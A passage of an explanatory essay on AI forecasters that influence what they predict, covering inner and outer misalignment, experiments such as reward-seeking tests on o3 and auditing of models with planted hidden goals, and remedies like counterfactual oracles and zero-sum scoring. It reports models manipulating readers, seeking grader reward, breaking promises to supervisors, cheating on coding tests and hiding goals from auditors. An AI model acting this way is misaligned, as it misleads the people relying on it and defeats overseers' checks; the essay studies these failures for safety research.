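| An accurate predictor imitates a dangerous AI | Outer | Outer | Outer | Outer |

The first two rows matter most for choosing a remedy. As with the two newspapers, ending selection on live outcomes fixes only the first fault. Ngo's definition and the 2019 definition distinguish these cases. Under the other two definitions, both cases can get the same label, so a developer who relied on that label might fix the wrong thing.

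The dispute over the universal prior is mostly about terminology. A better accuracy score on the available data won't solve the problem under either label, because the malign agents already predict that data well. Developers would have to change which explanations the learning process favours, or find a way to inspect the one it has adopted. The label also matters little for the tuning loop, where the obvious step is to change the loop, although calling the failure inner might lead someone to examine the network first.

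All four verdicts in the last row are the same, but the remedies differ. If "outer" refers to the training objective, the natural response is to train the model for something other than accurate imitation. Hubinger and colleagues think the predictor is already the model they wanted, so they would keep the objective and change the prompt.

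## Experiments that tell the failures apart

When a newspaper's predictor publishes a 95% chance of a run on a shaky but solvent bank, we can't tell from the number alone why the predictor chose it. Selection on live scores may have trained the predictor to round up. It may search for the forecast that events will match most closely, have the bank's failure as a goal, or optimise for whatever its grader rewards. Any of the routes to influence that Hudson lists could produce the same forecast.

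The predictor's later accuracy may not help tell the failures apart, because people can make even an aimless prediction come true. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose between taking one box and taking both, five times in a row, and learned after each round what an AI had predicted. The predictions followed a fixed script. When the AI always predicted that they would take both, its accuracy rose over the rounds entirely because participants changed their behaviour. When it always predicted one box, its accuracy stayed about the same.

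### What each cause predicts

An experimenter can separate the causes by changing one feature of the situation, such as whether anyone will read the forecast, and checking whether the forecast changes too. Suppose the response function is the straight line with an influence of 0.2 and an accurate public forecast of 70%, and that a run is also 70% likely if the newspaper seals the forecast in an envelope. An honest predictor gives 70% in both cases, while a predictor that searches for the best quadratic score gives 70% when the forecast is sealed and 76.7% when it is published.

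A change in the predictor's answer doesn't always indicate a fault. If the chance of a run were 65% with a sealed forecast and 70% with one published in the newspaper, an honest predictor would change its answer too. The experimenter therefore has to know how readers respond to forecasts, which they could learn by publishing randomly chosen ones and recording what happens.

The direction of the change helps distinguish a preference for predictability from a goal about banks. If the accurate public forecast is 30% instead of 70%, the best-scoring report is 23.3%. A predictor optimising its score therefore understates small risks and overstates large ones, while one whose goal was bank failures would overstate both.

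The experimenter can also let a forecast affect later questions, as Krueger and colleagues did in their unit tests for small learners. Suppose the honest forecast is 10%, the forecast can't affect this week's outcome, and any forecast of 50% or more makes all later questions trivial. Forecasting 50% lowers this week's expected quadratic score from 0.82 to 0.50, but raises the score on each later question from 0.82 to 1. A predictor that maximises its total score should therefore forecast 10% if one question follows and 50% if two do, while a myopic predictor should forecast 10% however many follow.

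The remaining features are the model's beliefs about training and about its grader. A deceptive model should start to serve its own goal once it believes training is over. A reward-seeking model would raise its forecasts if it learned that its grader favoured high ones, even if readers wanted accurate ones. The table lists the change expected from each cause.

| Cause | Readers will see the forecast | A bad forecast makes later questions easier | The model believes training is over | The grader favours high forecasts |
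| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest estimate | Changes only as publication changes the actual chance | No change | No change | No change |
| Habit of exaggerating | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Search for the best score on each question | Moves towards the more predictable outcome | No change | No change | No change |
| Search for the most accuracy over time | Moves towards the more predictable outcome | Gives up accuracy now | May start to give up accuracy | Rises only if this keeps training from changing the model |
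| Search for whatever the grader rewards | Depends on whether the grader scores what happens after publication | Changes only if the model values later rewards | Hard to predict, since there may be no grader to please | Rises |
| Hidden goal in the outside world | Moves whichever way serves the goal | Changes if that serves the goal | Starts to serve the goal | Rises while the model expects more training |

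These changes don't affect a habit of exaggerating, but experimenters can detect it by comparing the sealed forecasts with events, because the forecasts will be too high. Imitation of another author needs a separate test, in which the experimenter changes only the by-line in the prompt.

These experiments cannot distinguish outer from inner misalignment when each has produced a search for the best score. Such a search behaves the same way whether developers selected it on live outcomes or it arose from training on an archive. Telling the two apart requires examining how the developers trained the model, or retraining it without live selection to see whether the behaviour returns.

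### Tests proposed for language models

Hubinger and colleagues proposed a set of such tests in 2023. To look for self-fulfilling prophecies, they would tell a language model that people will try to do whatever it predicts. They would then ask it about something that could be complex, such as which experiment the researchers will run next and what the result will be. A model that prefers predictable outcomes should favour simple experiments. A model might favour simple experiments anyway, so they would ask again after telling it that they will ignore its answer.

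The two answers could differ even if the model isn't optimising for predictability. A chat assistant that predicts people will follow its answer may treat the question as a request for advice and suggest something easy to carry out. To check, experimenters could offer a choice between a complicated experiment with a predictable result and a simple one with an uncertain result, such as the number of heads in 100 coin tosses. A model optimising for predictability should favour the complicated experiment.

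The other tests involve something the model might care about, which for a predictor would be accuracy. Experimenters could tell the model that a bad answer now will make it much more accurate later, or that the benefit will go to a future version of the model with different goals. They could tell it that gradient descent will keep only models that answer this question badly. They could also have the model grade its own answer to a difficult question and see whether it rates the answer too highly.

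Hubinger and colleagues warn that these tests can't rule out deception, because a deceptive model could give whatever answers look harmless. They suggest using the tests to look for early signs that deception is becoming more likely. The tests can also give a false positive, since a predictor may answer like an agent because it is predicting one. Comparing the model with people helps a little, because a model that behaves much more like an agent than people do isn't just predicting an ordinary person. It might still be predicting an unusually agentic character. The tests also require a model that hasn't been trained on such questions, because developers could train a model to give any answer they liked.

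No known published study has run the self-fulfilling-prophecy test on a language model, even though several groups trained language models as forecasters in 2025 and 2026. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) called for research on self-fulfilling forecasts and their effects on society.

*Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) gives some indirect evidence about whether models make their own later predictions easier. It compared base language models with versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. After this training, simple classifiers could use a model's internal values to predict the next few tokens of its own text more accurately, because the trained models wrote more predictable text. Optimising for long-run accuracy would also make a model's text more predictable. But this training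 rewarded answers people liked, so the predictability may be a by-product, and a test that measured only predictability could give a false positive.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Experiments with other kinds of model show how to separate two goals that coincide in training. Two 2022 papers, one by Langosco and colleagues and one by Shah and colleagues, described a game-playing agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. The reward was sound but training had produced a different goal, making this a real case of the failure that the 2019 example of red doors had illustrated. The two goals lead to the same behaviour as long as the coin stays at the right-hand end, so an experimenter has to move the coin to tell them apart.

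For a language model, the developers' wishes and the grader's approval can coincide in the same way. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader preferred one way of writing code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If R is how often a copy uses the first style, the measure is

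R(grader prefers it, users don't) − R(users prefer it, grader doesn't).

A positive difference means the model tends to side with the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds so that rates near 0% or 100% didn't hide an effect.

The documents gave the grader and users opposing style preferences to avoid a false positive seen in earlier trials. When the documents in those trials gave only one party's preference, models inferred that the others shared it. A model could then adopt the grader's preferred style in order to please users. The documents also never showed AI systems adopting a style, since a model might imitate them.

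Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but models can recognise that as a test. In one example, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice. The test would give a false negative, because the model would look loyal to users while following the grader.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it slightly favoured the grader over users even for the version trained to please users. The researchers attribute this partly to weak training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

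They then compared versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages, early to late, of the reinforcement learning that gave it its capabilities, before any safety training. They tested three pairs of coding styles, such as single or double quotation marks, and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents set two other parties against each other, the differences changed much less. The shift towards the grader was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about a broken promise, but results were mixed on two of the other main sets of tasks.

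In the broken-promise task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish the task. One copy of the model received documents in which the grader rewards finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy received documents with the two preferences swapped.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
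| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late one. A task about falsifying regulatory reports showed the same pattern. The late version was already breaking its promise close to 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the effect came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which made it keep its promise.

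The method also worked on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating one. For Kimi K2.5, the corresponding shifts were 2 and 15 points.

This is good evidence that the late version's honesty depended on what it believed its grader rewarded, and that reinforcement learning strengthened this dependence. It doesn't show why the model follows the grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might value reward for its own sake or seek it to protect another goal from training, and their test gives the same result in both cases. The evidence also comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks. Null results are hard to interpret because the researchers had to revise the documents many times before the method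 worked reliably, so the small project that found no effect in Olmo 3 could have missed one.

These results don't settle the question for pure predictors. A grader scored the o3 versions throughout their reinforcement learning, but a model trained only to predict text has had no such grader. The tasks also involved code and promises, where giving an answer couldn't make it true. A predictor could ignore its grader and still choose self-fulfilling forecasts.

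However, Højmark and colleagues note that the method could measure other tendencies. Experimenters could train one copy of a forecaster on documents describing how newspapers publish its forecasts, and another on documents describing how an archive seals them. Comparing the two copies' forecasts of the same events would show whether expecting readers changes the forecast, without using a prompt that looks like a test.

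### Searching for a planted goal

The tests so far require an experimenter to guess what goal the model might have. Auditors of a new model usually don't know its goal, so researchers have practised on models with goals they planted themselves. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported on an AI agent that tried to uncover the goal of a model trained to hide it. The agent succeeded in only 13% of runs, and it tended to keep pursuing its early ideas. To counter this, the researchers pooled the findings of many agents, which raised the success rate to 42%. Three of four human teams had solved the same challenge earlier. Anthropic had used this challenge while developing the agent, so the rates may not carry over to other models.

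*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations, others from documents describing it. All were then trained not to confess. An AI auditor investigated each model and made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

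The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many openings for the target to complete. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned it from conversations and received stronger training against confessing.

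At the lower rate, an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose audits of harmless models never find anything, and an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. An audit that finds nothing would reduce that chance only to about 8%. The ten guesses also make false positives hard to judge, because the auditor is not penalised for wrong guesses.

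Asking a model about its goals produces false positives too. In *Did you lie?* (2026), the unmodified Llama 3.3 70B wrongly confessed on 4 of 22 questions about hidden objectives. When Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted models' internal values to make them more honest, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The auditor followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

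Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on to make models describe what they had learned. They trained it on hundreds of models with planted behaviours, then attached it to new models. It raised the success rate on AuditBench to 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their best tool, so the add-on's lead may be small.

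Their most relevant test for learned objectives used a model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, which scores answers during training. The model reported 16 of its 52 planted behaviours with the add-on and 2 without it. It never reported the goal behind them, which was to get high scores. An audit can therefore find many of the behaviours a learned objective produces without identifying the objective.

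The add-on also raised false alarms. It reported such behaviour in 33% of its answers on two models trained to hide their abilities, but also in 15.8% of its answers on models that weren't hiding abilities. If one model in a hundred hid its abilities, a single such report would raise the probability that a given model was doing so from 1% to only about 2%.

An audit's result also depends on what the auditor has read. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) had AI auditors try to provoke cheating on coding tasks, and judges scored the cheating from 1 to 10. In one pairing of auditor and target, giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3. In another, giving the auditor records of the target's past behaviour raised the average from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that rise also occurred when the auditor saw only the abstract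 of a paper on a related test, so the auditor seems to have learned mainly what kind of cheating to look for.

Models may also detect that they are being audited, and a deceptive one would then behave as it did in training. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how hard it was to distinguish audits for cheating from real use. Audits passed as real use 4.6% of the time, or 32.8% when the auditor had real system prompts, tools and codebases. The extra realism didn't significantly change how often the models cheated.

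It is also unclear how well these success rates apply to goals that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results on planted behaviours can vary a lot with how researchers trained the model. A goal that emerged gradually over a long training run might leave fainter traces than one added by brief extra training.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability methods can test whether something inside a model causes a behaviour, which is hard to establish from the model's answers alone. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes models with three planted objectives, including promoting a fictional brand of mousse. The researchers found internal features that activated on text about the planted objective. When they suppressed these features during a response, the planted behaviour fell from 100% to zero. Højmark and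 colleagues cite a similar result for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, where suppressing a representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

These tools help auditors less consistently when nobody knows what to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their auditor a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal values into features that people can interpret. On a model that was quietly hostile to AI regulation, the autoencoder raised the auditor's successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. On a model that cheated on programming problems, it revealed features about the format of such problems, but the auditor still failed to guess the behaviour. On the models with stronger training against confessing, interpretability tools made the auditor slightly worse on average.

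Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal values, can mislead in a different way. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) discusses earlier work that found half of their free-form answers too generic to check. An oracle may also reconstruct the text near the values it reads and answer from that, without detecting anything hidden. To rule this out, the researchers tested four oracles on a secret word that never appeared in the text. All four beat the one-in-twenty success rate of guessing, and their more confident answers were more often right.

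These methods could produce a false positive specific to forecasters. Auditors might find that the network represents how readers will react and conclude that it seeks influence, but an honest predictor needs the same representation to make forecasts that are accurate after publication. The network would be suspicious if it compared the scores that different forecasts would earn once readers had reacted. If auditors could suppress that comparison and leave the model of readers intact, the forecaster in the earlier example should publish 70% instead of 76.7%.

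## Changing the question, the score or the training process

Suppose auditors find that the newspaper's forecaster publishes 76.7% instead of 70% because it compares the scores that different forecasts would earn. Its developers could ask it a different question, score its answers differently or change how they train it. Several such remedies remove the reward for influencing readers, but fewer of them help if the network has learned a goal of its own.

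### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes one way to change the question, called a "counterfactual Oracle". A random device picks a small share of the questions, say one in a hundred, and hides the predictor's answers to them. An automatic system waits for the outcome and then scores each hidden answer. For every other question, the developers give the predictor a score of zero and shut it down before anybody reads its answer.

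Write E for the event that the device hides the forecast, and r for the chance of a run in that case. A forecast p then has an expected score of

P(E) × S(p, r).

Nobody reads a hidden forecast, so r doesn't depend on p, and the best report under a strictly proper score is r. The forecaster could still frighten depositors with the 99 out of 100 forecasts that the newspaper prints, but this wouldn't improve its score.

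The drawback is that the forecast describes what would happen if nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a forecast was published, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. An accurate public forecast would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network was trained only on hidden forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero, but when its forecasts were published, actual profits were 30% higher than predicted.

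Sometimes people want to know what happens when the forecast is hidden. In the intensive-care example, a patient's risk of death was 90% without extra care and 20% with it, and no public forecast was accurate. If patients with hidden forecasts get no extra care, the best report is 90%. The hospital then gives extra care to everyone whose forecast it reads, and 20 in 100 of those patients die instead of 90. But if the hospital gives extra care whenever it has no forecast, the best report is 20%, and the patients whose forecasts it reads get no extra care. Designers therefore have to decide what people will do when they have no forecast. Withholding extra care in those cases works here, but it means an occasional patient goes without, because the predictor needs such cases to learn from.

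The automatic system must also be able to score the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, a question that is useful only if somebody carries out the treatment even when the device hides the answer. Learning is slow, too. If the device hides one answer in a hundred, the predictor needs a million questions to get ten thousand scores.

This remedy fixes the outer misalignment of the first newspaper's forecaster, which developers had selected on live outcomes. It does much less about inner misalignment. Training on hidden answers resembles training on an archive, so a network could still learn the same search as the second newspaper's forecaster and publish 95% for the shaky bank. The safety argument assumes that the system maximises the reward its designers wrote down, but training may not produce such a system.

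The same paper has a second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers that people consider safe. This addresses Armstrong's later worry about long outputs that contain a message or a plan. It doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, because people read every answer, and an answer of "run" or "no run" can be enough to make itself true. The predictor must also optimise only the score of its current answer. Otherwise, if people judge any message of up to 5 bits safe, two predictors could each supply half of a harmful 10-bit message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise scoring one answer fully before asking for the next.

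### When other predictors bring the influence back

If the device hides an answer, people may be tempted to ask another predictor the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this, because the hidden answer would then describe a world in which people read the other predictor's answer.

The incentive to exaggerate can return in full if the two predictors are alike. Suppose two newspapers use copies of one model, and one hides its forecast while the other publishes. As before, the accurate public forecast is 70% and published forecasts have an influence of 0.2. The hidden forecast affects nothing, but if the copy producing it reasons that the other copy will reach the same answer, it may choose as though it were setting both forecasts. Its best report under the quadratic score is then 76.7%, the same as for a published forecast. If it expects the other copy to match its answer half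 the time and to publish 70% otherwise, the effective influence is 0.1 and the best report is 72.5%.

Whether this happens depends on how the model reasons about its choices. A model that considers only the effects of its own answer would treat the other copy's forecast as fixed and report the probability of a run given that forecast.

Hubinger and colleagues face the same difficulty in getting a language model to predict a world in which nobody uses its output. Describing such a world in the prompt is risky because people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model may infer that something strange has happened, such as a deceptive AI taking over. The researchers suggest that people commit in advance to ignoring the output whenever a random number generator produces a certain number. The prompt can then describe a case where that number came up. This makes the situation less strange,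 but the model might still infer that somebody tampered with the generator.

Even with a perfect random number generator, the other predictors might predict what this model would have written, and people might act on their predictions. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the prompt probably has to describe a world with no powerful AI systems. This condition is stricter than the one they needed to stop a model from imitating dangerous AIs, which only excluded malign ones. It also has the earlier problem that an existing AI could fake whatever the prompt describes.

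Asking about the past is another way to prevent a forecast from causing what it predicts. Developers could train a model on data up to the end of one year, finish building it the following summer, and ask only about the months in between. A newspaper could use such questions to check its forecaster, but not to warn depositors about next week. Developers could also train on recent data and ask about a past that differs from the real one. Hubinger and colleagues find this promising if the model generalises well, because it could predict long stretches of research in a history without AI. However, the model's answers may stay too close to the real events in its training data.

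Another weakness of both versions is that the model has information about its own existence. It might treat its creation as a fixed fact and make every history it generates lead to that creation, and it could then predict itself. It might also lack a definite date for its creation, and so predict a period in which it already existed. If similar models existed in the period it is predicting, the problem of the two newspapers would return.

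Hubinger and colleagues would prefer a predictor that never takes its own influence into account, whatever the question. They call this property "consequence-blindness", a term from Hudson and Treutlein's *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. It would remove the incentive to seek influence, but it is hard to define. A prediction can affect its own accuracy through its readers, through other AIs that anticipate it, or by changing which questions people ask next. Historical data doesn't settle how a model will treat these effects, because it contains no cases in which the model's forecasts changed events, and none in which they should have changed events but didn't. A model that reasons only about what its answers cause would ignore correlations with other models, and one that reasons still more narrowly would also ignore its effect on other agents. Nobody knows how to control which way of reasoning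 a network learns.

### Making small errors expensive

Developers who want forecasts of the world after the forecast is published can keep the question and change the scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that, when there are two possible outcomes, a suitable proper scoring rule makes the report with the highest expected score as accurate as the designer likes. To guarantee this with their earlier bound on the error, the designer needs a rule under which an honest forecaster's expected score, plotted against probability, has a slope that is small relative to its curvature at every point.

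An exponential has this property. If an honest forecast of p has an expected score of e^(Kp), the slope is K times the score and the bend is K² times the score, so the ratio of slope to bend is 1/K everywhere. With influence a, the error is at most a/K. For the straight-line forecaster with a = 0.2 and K = 20, the best report is 71.25%, which makes the true chance of a run 70.25%. Under the quadratic score, the best report was 76.7% and the true chance was 71.3%.

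The drawback is that this score penalises mistakes far more at some probabilities than at others. The penalty for a small misreport is larger where the curve bends more sharply. At K = 20, the penalty for the same mistake is 28 times as large near two thirds as near one half, and about 9 million times as large near 90% as near 10%. If influence could be as strong as one-for-one, keeping the error below one percentage point would take K = 100, and the penalty would be 17 million times as large near two thirds as near one half. A model trained on this score might learn to be precise about likely events and learn almost nothing about the rest. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that any proper score that guarantees a small error must penalise mistakes exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, even if one only considers probabilities between 25% and 75%.

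An exponential score also favours one of the two outcomes. With K = 20, the best report for the bank with accurate forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% is about 95%, and a run follows about 93% of the time. If the designer swaps the outcomes, so that the score rises with the chance of no run, the best report is about 8% and a run follows about 9% of the time. Both forecasts are nearly accurate, but the first usually ruins the bank. Designers who know which outcome is worse could choose the score that favours the other one. But they would then be rewarding the predictor for bringing about the outcome they prefer, which prediction-only systems were supposed to avoid.

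Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no proper score can do the same for three or more outcomes. The exponential score illustrates a likely reason. It bends sharply in one direction, from "no run" to "run", but a forecast over three outcomes can also move in a second direction, in which the score may hardly bend. This remedy is therefore of little use for language models, which spread their probability over thousands of possible tokens.

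Dividing influence over the forecast among many predictors avoids the problem of scores altogether. In a prediction market, many traders bet on an outcome and the price serves as the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues showed in a simple model that if each trader has little weight, the market settles close to an accurate forecast, because a trader who can barely move the price has little to gain by steering it. However, if forecasts of 10% and 90% would each be accurate once made, the market may settle on either just as easily.

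### Forecasts for each possible decision

Forecasts often affect outcomes by changing what somebody decides. One possible response is to ask for a separate forecast for each option, such as a hospital patient's risk with and without extra care. Once the hospital has chosen an option, the forecast for that option can no longer change the choice, but the forecasts can still affect which option the hospital chooses.

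Othman and Sandholm published an example in 2010, which Hudson retells. Suppose a manager always chooses whichever of two plans has the higher forecast chance of success. Plan A would succeed half the time and plan B a quarter of the time. The predictor knows these probabilities and receives a log score for its forecast of the chosen plan.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Plan chosen | Expected log score |
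| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 25% | A | −0.69 |
| 20% | 25% | B | −0.56 |

The honest forecasts lead the manager to choose plan A, which has a 50% chance of success, so a perfect forecast scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. By understating A's chances, the predictor gets the manager to choose B instead. Its forecast for B is correct and scores 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75, or −0.56, on average. This halves the manager's chance of success, and the results would not reveal the lie, because nobody tries plan A.

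The intensive-care unit has the same problem. The patient's risk is 20% with extra care and 90% without it. Under the quadratic score, an honest forecast gets 0.68 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. The predictor therefore does best by forecasting a risk above 90% with extra care, which makes the care look useless. Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast, no score that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this with a single predictor.

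Hudson's solution is to ask two predictors and score each by how much it beats the other. If the manager chooses plan A, the first predictor's score is

s(its forecast for A) − s(the other's forecast for A),

where s is an ordinary proper score. An easier plan raises both terms equally, so neither predictor gains from it. For each plan, the manager relies on whichever forecast is more favourable. The next table applies this to the same plans, with the log score. Any forecast not mentioned is honest.

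| First predictor | Second predictor | Plan chosen | First predictor's expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | Honest | A | 0 |
| Gives A only 20% | Honest | A | −0.22 |
| Gives B 90% | Honest | B | −1.19 |
| Gives A only 20% | Gives A only 20% | B | 0 |
| Honest | Gives A only 20% | A | +0.22 |

Understating A no longer works, because the manager still has the other predictor's honest forecast. Overstating B changes the decision, but the first predictor has then made a bad forecast for the plan the manager tries. If both understate A, they tie, and either could score higher by forecasting honestly. Hudson proved that the manager gets the best plan whenever neither predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts. Among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum score rewards honesty, so developers are unlikely to arrive at it by accident.

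The proof assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities and that each treats the other's forecasts as fixed. The second assumption could fail for two copies of one model. If each copy expected the other to match its forecast, it would expect a score of zero whatever forecast it gave, and the competition would no longer reward honesty.

Predictors also have only a weak incentive to be honest about the plans that the manager rejects, since nobody finds out what those plans would have led to. The manager could address this by sometimes picking a plan at random. Earlier work required giving every plan some chance of being picked, including disastrous ones, but Hudson showed that with competing predictors it is enough to randomise among plans the manager would be willing to try.

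Vague options also let a forecast influence what happens. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, the forecast can still affect which dish they order there, and a pessimistic one might lead them to order something cheap. A decision-maker can describe the options in more detail, but then there are far more of them to compare. Hudson showed that repeatedly comparing one half of the options with the other preserves the incentive to be honest, so ten comparisons are enough for about a thousand options.

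### Testing competition in a toy world

Hudson tested the method in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences favoured the actions whose forecasts looked best. Hudson deliberately included the forecasts' effect on that decision in the training gradient, so the ordinary score directly rewarded manipulation.

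Models trained on the ordinary score became the most accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, at about the point when the decision-maker's results stopped improving. The effect reinforced itself because once a model's forecast for an action was poor, the gradient pushed the model towards forecasts that kept the decision-maker from choosing that action.

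For the zero-sum score, each model competed against itself. In one version, the opposing forecasts came from an identical copy, and the training update treated them as constant. In the other, randomly switching off parts of the network produced two slightly different forecasts. Both versions became more accurate across all the actions, and the decision-maker's results improved for longer and ended up better.

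A second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate the decision. Removing the gradient through the decision, which amounts to training on recorded outcomes, reduced the manipulation. Competition between identical forecasts had nearly the same effect. Competition between slightly different forecasts reduced manipulation faster and by more than removing the gradient did. Hudson suspects that the differences help because the more accurate forecast gains when the decision-maker picks an action that both had been discouraging.

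The second experiment suggests that developers who find a manipulative forecaster might have to do more than retrain it on an archive. But the experiments used small networks in an artificial world, and these had learned to manipulate because the score rewarded it. The experiments don't test whether competition would change a predictor with a goal of its own. For example, a deceptive model with the goal of getting the manager to choose plan B might make forecasts that serve that goal even if they lower its score.

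### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues designed the most ambitious proposal, a "disinterested" Predictor that gives probabilities for true-or-false statements. Its training objective is zero only when those probabilities match a Bayesian posterior, obtained by updating a broad prior on a fixed dataset of the labelled statements described earlier.

Under consequence-invariance, nothing in training that favours one version of the Predictor over another may depend on what a deployed prediction caused, or on what anyone predicts or hopes it will cause. This applies to the loss, the updates and the choice between saved versions. The condition rules out reinforcement learning on the results of published forecasts, population-based training on live scores, and choosing the saved version with the best record in the newspaper. Developers may still add what happened after deployment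 to the dataset for a later training run, where it counts as ordinary evidence.

The formal definition uses symmetries that rearrange possible futures but leave the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its rearranged counterpart alike, so it can't favour one of two equally likely futures. To show how such a symmetry constrains a predictor, Bengio and colleagues use the example of a marker that moves left or right along a line and follows the published forecast. Every forecast between 25% and 75% comes true. If a predictor respects the mirror symmetry and gives a 60% chance of a step to the right at position 3, it must give 40% at position −3. It therefore can't steer the marker towards position 5 from both sides, but it could still steer it towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

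The design also treats a published forecast as an intervention. Learning that a newspaper printed 95% is evidence that the bank was already in trouble, but if we imagine setting the printed figure to 95%, we learn nothing about the bank's past and need to consider only what readers will do next. Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to answer questions about such interventions, without any training signal flowing back through the published forecast. It can then give the chance of a run for each figure the newspaper might print, which is the response function.

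Ordinary code around the Predictor then selects what to publish, using rules that people can inspect. For the bank, it would find all three accurate forecasts and could choose the one with the lowest predicted harm. This moves the choice from the network, where nobody had specified how to make it, to people. It is the only remedy here that directly settles which of several accurate forecasts to publish.

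It works less well when no accurate forecast exists. Bengio and colleagues allow the code to publish the forecast that comes closest to being accurate. In the intensive-care unit this is 70%, which leaves the patient without extra care. They also include a guardrail that withholds a forecast if publishing it would raise the predicted risk of harm compared with giving no answer. If patients without a forecast get no extra care either, a forecast of 70% doesn't raise the risk, so the guardrail doesn't withhold it. The hospital would do better to ask for the risk without extra care, which is 90%. The paper states that the guardrail assumes that giving no answer is the cautious option.

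### A bound on dangerous predictors

Removing the reward for influence doesn't guarantee that training never produces a harmful predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues therefore tried to bound the probability that it does. They call a predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, using it would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount compared with never answering. Their theorem is

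P(training has produced a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

Suppose we sort untrained, randomly initialised networks into narrow bands by loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and C is the largest factor by which training multiplies any band's share of dangerous predictors. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million at every step of training.

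The bound holds because the dangerous share within each band after training is at most C times its starting value, and so at most C × R. Every trained predictor falls into some band, so the overall share can't be higher than that either. The remaining question is whether C and R are small, and nobody can calculate either for a real system.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because the harms they consider would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the Predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms its users. To let this happen, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If each mistake had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They expect C to be small because training has no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only through an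 accidental correlation with something it does select for.

The theorem doesn't assume that mistakes are independent, and the chatbot figure is only an illustration. But a learned optimiser's mistakes would not be independent, because one goal inside the network could produce all 10,000 together. If one network in a million had such a goal, R would be at least about one in a million, however many mistakes the harm required.

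The paper argues that it doesn't matter whether the Predictor's mistakes come from an inner optimiser. At the lowest possible loss, the Predictor matches the posterior on every question, so it can't also pursue another goal. At higher losses, an inner optimiser has to cause the same coordinated pattern of wrong answers as any other fault, and the bound covers that pattern whatever its cause. Training also doesn't reward the optimiser for influencing future data, because the dataset is fixed.

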